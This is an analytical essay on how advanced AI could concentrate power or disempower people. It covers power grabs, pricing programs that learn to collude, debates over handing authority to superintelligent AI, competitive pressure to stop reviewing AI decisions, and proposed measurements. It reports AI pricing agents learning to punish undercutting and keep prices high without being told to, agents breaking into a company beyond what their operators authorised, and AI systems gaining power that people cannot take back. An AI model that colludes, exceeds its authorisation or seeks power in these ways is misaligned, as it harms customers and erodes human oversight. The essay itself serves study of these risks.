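A power grab is the use of AI to take over an existing institution. A group could do this by planting secret loyalties, exploiting a faulty chain of command, or hacking into another country's military AI. But seizing one institution would not be enough, because no government or company today makes all the important decisions.

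Economic forces might make a group so rich that it could ignore institutions without seizing them. A company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow the rest of the world combined, or be the first to claim resources in space. Hadshar calls these routes quite speculative. The reasoning is that large projects have always needed many people who found them at least acceptable, while AI workers would not need persuading. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

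Epistemic interference could come from secrecy, biased advisers, lobbying tailored to each legislator (including offers of help with re-election), or change too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three and thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration by itself. It would make the other two easier, because people need to know what is happening to organise against it.

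In the essay's fictional scenario, AI companies pay most of America's federal taxes by 2032. By 2035 the leading executives could openly seize control of the council that oversees AI, but they don't need to, because many small nudges from their systems already bring every major decision into line with their wishes. The nudges work while the country depends on the companies for money and advice, so the scenario is consistent with Hadshar's doubt that epistemic interference alone would be enough.

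Suppose a council makes 1,000 close decisions, half of which would normally go the company's way, and biased advice raises this share to 55 per cent. The company wins 50 more decisions, though nobody could identify which ones the advice had changed. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 16, so an investigator with the full record could detect the bias if she knew that half was the right benchmark. That benchmark would be hard to establish if every adviser used the company's models.

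In September 2026, Dean Ball warned about states that no longer need to bargain with their people. He supported the warning by quoting the philosopher David Hume, who observed that political leaders have nothing to support them but opinion. In Ball's view, people could keep electing representatives and still have little power, much as a constitution can promise freedoms that nobody can enforce.

Ball does not argue for making AI as decentralised as possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others would also be badly balanced. He prefers the approach of America's founders, who accepted some concentration of power and tried to set the ambitions of powerful people against one another. His position therefore depends on how many independent centres of power remain, and that number could fall if the courts, the army and the legislature all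 came to rely on the same AI supplier.

### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

AI systems might also gain power themselves. Some of the most relevant experiments show that pricing programs can learn to extract money from customers without anyone telling them to cooperate with each other.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simple learning programs sold similar products in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose a price from a list, recorded the profit, and updated its estimate of how well that price worked given the previous prices. At first the programs often picked prices at random, and later they mostly picked the ones that had worked best. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

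The researchers measured the outcome as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopoly. The average was about 0.85. If two clearing houses would earn $100,000 each in competition and $150,000 each by acting as one, programs like these would bring each of them about $142,500, at their customers' expense.

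The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the next few periods both returned to the high price. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices up. The measure fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

Learning typically took about 850,000 periods. A seller that changed its price every minute would need more than a year and a half, and a real market would not stay still for that long. Language models remove much of this difficulty, because they have already learned about markets from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level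 within a few hundred periods. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they also reminded the agent that a lower price would usually sell more. The agents wrote in some of their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war.

These results come from simulations, but a study of German petrol stations is consistent with them. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that in local markets with only two stations, profit margins rose if both appeared to adopt pricing software, but not if only one did. They inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in how the stations set prices.

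All this is good evidence that programs can extract money through high prices without an agreement. Cartel law in the United States and Europe generally requires agreement or contact between competitors, so it may not cover programs that learn independently to keep prices high. The same findings are much weaker evidence that AI systems can gain at humans' expense, because the money went to the programs' owners, who could have switched the programs off. Ball, writing about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, says that agents can build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators did not anticipate or authorise.

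AI systems themselves would gain only if they held resources or decision-making power that people could not take back. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay Ball adapted from an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, describes how this could happen without theft or rebellion. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better than people can, even people with AI help. Human owners would only slow it down by intervening, so competition gives them a strong incentive to stop. If this happened across the economy, markets might eventually serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

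### Handing over decisions on purpose

Ball's title refers to the belief that the end of human primacy is inevitable and perhaps for the best. He thinks this belief is common in the AI industry but rarely stated openly. Others have since called it handoverism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes its optimistic form, in which people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction a superintelligent AI decides. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would rather let such an AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could be sure of the AI's alignment, or when most of humanity would have consented.

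On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, according to a summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against giving up human control. An Anthropic slide from several years earlier had described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up.

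Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting this. In a reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares rule by AI to autocracy, which people have defended since ancient times as faster and more decisive than democracy. Even if that were true, he argues, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He treats automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug as a separate question, on which his view is mixed. He would consider limits on letting AI build the next generation of AI, and on automation that destroys jobs too quickly. He also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

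It is hard to tell from this exchange what people inside Anthropic believe. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the executives who criticised the view compete with the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveyed the dispute in his newsletter thezvi, found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

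Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei says, a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it. Asking the public how an AI should behave, as Anthropic did with about 1,000 Americans, leaves the company to decide whether to build it and how to use the answers. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's private beliefs, and it applies equally to Anthropic's rivals.

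Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear in extreme cases, but AI could move gradually from doing tasks to governing. A government might automate its tax assessments one year, its benefit decisions the next and its budget forecasts the year after, and never hold a vote on whether AI should govern. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover would be unpopular but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but Mowshowitz points out that this would need a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

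Preventing AI systems from gaining power could also give a few people more power. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball's lecture considered restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objects that this would create a government-backed monopoly.

### Honest assistants and absent owners

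The most hopeful reply to all three accounts is that aligned AI, which does what the people it serves intend, could help owners and voters keep control. If a grower's assistant is honest and far more capable than she is, it can read every contract and warn her before she loses influence.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects that even if developers align each AI to its user, people would voluntarily give AI more and more power, because those who did would outperform those who did not. Suppose a hundred growers each have an aligned assistant and spend a day a week reviewing its decisions. A grower who stops reviewing can answer buyers sooner and takes sales from the others.

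| | Most others keep reviewing | Most others stop |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps reviewing | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| She stops | $10,500 | $10,000 |

Stopping earns her $500 more whatever the others do. If she asks her assistant which choice earns more, it will truthfully tell her to stop. Once all the growers have stopped, they each earn $10,000, as before, but none of them understands the business well enough to take it back.

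The assistants might also rescue the growers by warning them where this was leading and negotiating an agreement to keep the weekly review, with little sacrifice from anyone. People often fail to make such agreements because bargaining among a hundred parties is slow and cheating is hard to see, and good AI could help with both. It is less clear whether it would do so between competing companies or countries, since each might fear that the other was automating in secret.

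Alignment also leaves open who gains, because that depends on who owns the AI. If aligned systems do all the work and pass the income to their owners, AI systems have gained no power, but people who own little have lost what they earned by working. Voters could tax the owners and share the proceeds, as Norway does with its oil income. Hadshar, Ball, and Drago and Laine worry most about whether voters would still have the power to do this.

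### Whether competition spreads the gains

*Extreme power concentration* lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may turn out less capable than many people expect, or may speed up its own development only slightly, so that slower companies catch up. Progress might depend more on running models for longer and less on very expensive training, which could put strong models in more hands. Competition would then give most people access to good AI and narrow the differences in what people can do.

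Whether one country could outgrow the rest depends heavily on how fast the others catch up. A country that starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows by 30 per cent a year would need longer to do so if the others grew faster.

| Growth elsewhere | Leader passes half of the world economy | Leader passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | after about 5 years | after about 24 years |
| 20% a year | after about 14 years | after about 71 years |
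| 27% a year | after about 47 years | after about 244 years |

The leader therefore has to keep nearly everyone else from using similar technology for decades, even though other countries have strong reasons to copy, buy or steal it. Growing to more than half of the world economy is much easier, and might already give a country a great deal of power over the others.

Competition is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment because it causes the problem. Kulveit and colleagues and Ball both expect people to give up control mainly to avoid losing to others who already have. More competition would weaken any single company, but it would also make it harder for each company to keep people involved. The lower prices it brings would not give anyone a vote, and they would help only people who still have an income.

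### People who notice and resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička writes that the only feedback in their account makes matters worse. He argues that people also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and that their reaction can slow, divert or reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new weapon to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

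Jedlička does not expect this to make the future calm. People act on what they believe is coming, as when depositors empty a sound bank because of a rumour that it is bankrupt. He calls the AI equivalent a social singularity, in which the expectation of superintelligence causes a sudden break in society before the technology exists. He thinks the gradual accounts are probably wrong about how smooth the path will be, but that the conflict they leave out could also be dangerous.

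His criticism is a good reason not to extend present trends in a straight line. The dispute over handing decisions to AI has already drawn in politicians such as Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who insisted that authority belongs to humans and not machines. But opposition also has to be effective. Hadshar notes that if AI did all the economic and military work, a strike would no longer hurt the rulers. People would therefore have to act while employers and governments still needed them, when they would have less evidence of harm. Resistance could also help someone else take power, for instance a leader who promised to control the AI companies and then kept their systems for himself.

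### From lost influence to catastrophe

Even if the objections fail and most people lose much of their influence, this would not by itself be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path to permanent disempowerment in which people transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence, because people who delegate decisions may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. For example, a patient who follows her surgeon's advice has not lost power over her life if she can choose another surgeon.

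Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people must lose power if AI systems gain substantial power. He argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he regards the case for expecting such AI as speculative. He also points out that it matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

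Hadshar considers reasons why even extreme concentration of power might be tolerable. AI could create enough wealth for everyone to live well if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to persecute opponents. She does not find these arguments very convincing, because people would depend entirely on the goodwill of rulers they could not remove, and those rulers might be cruel even if they had no need to be. Concentration might also lower other risks, such as war between great powers or the spread of biological weapons, and she thinks it unclear whether it would make AI safer or more dangerous overall.

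### What measurement could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. As automation advances, statisticians can measure what share of national income goes to workers and what share of government revenue comes from taxing them. If both fell sharply and governments still funded schools and obeyed election results, that would count against the intelligence curse. It would count in favour if governments that relied on AI revenue began to neglect their citizens while similar governments that didn't rely on it kept serving theirs. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from that of human labour. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to require reports on how much of their AI development work companies have automated.

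Researchers could also run experiments in which competing groups receive aligned assistants, to see whether the groups agree to keep reviewing the assistants' work. They could ask officials who supervise an AI system to take over its tasks for a week, to see whether the officials still can. Market simulations with language models can already show how instructions, the number of sellers and the means of communication affect prices. These experiments could show whether people keep or lose control under more modest automation, but not what superintelligent AI would do.

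Some of the dispute is about values. Even if Teslo and Alexander agreed on every forecast, including that a superintelligent AI would be benevolent and that people would live long, comfortable lives under it, they might still disagree about whether to accept its rule. Teslo thinks people would lose something important by no longer deciding their own future, however well the AI decided it for them.
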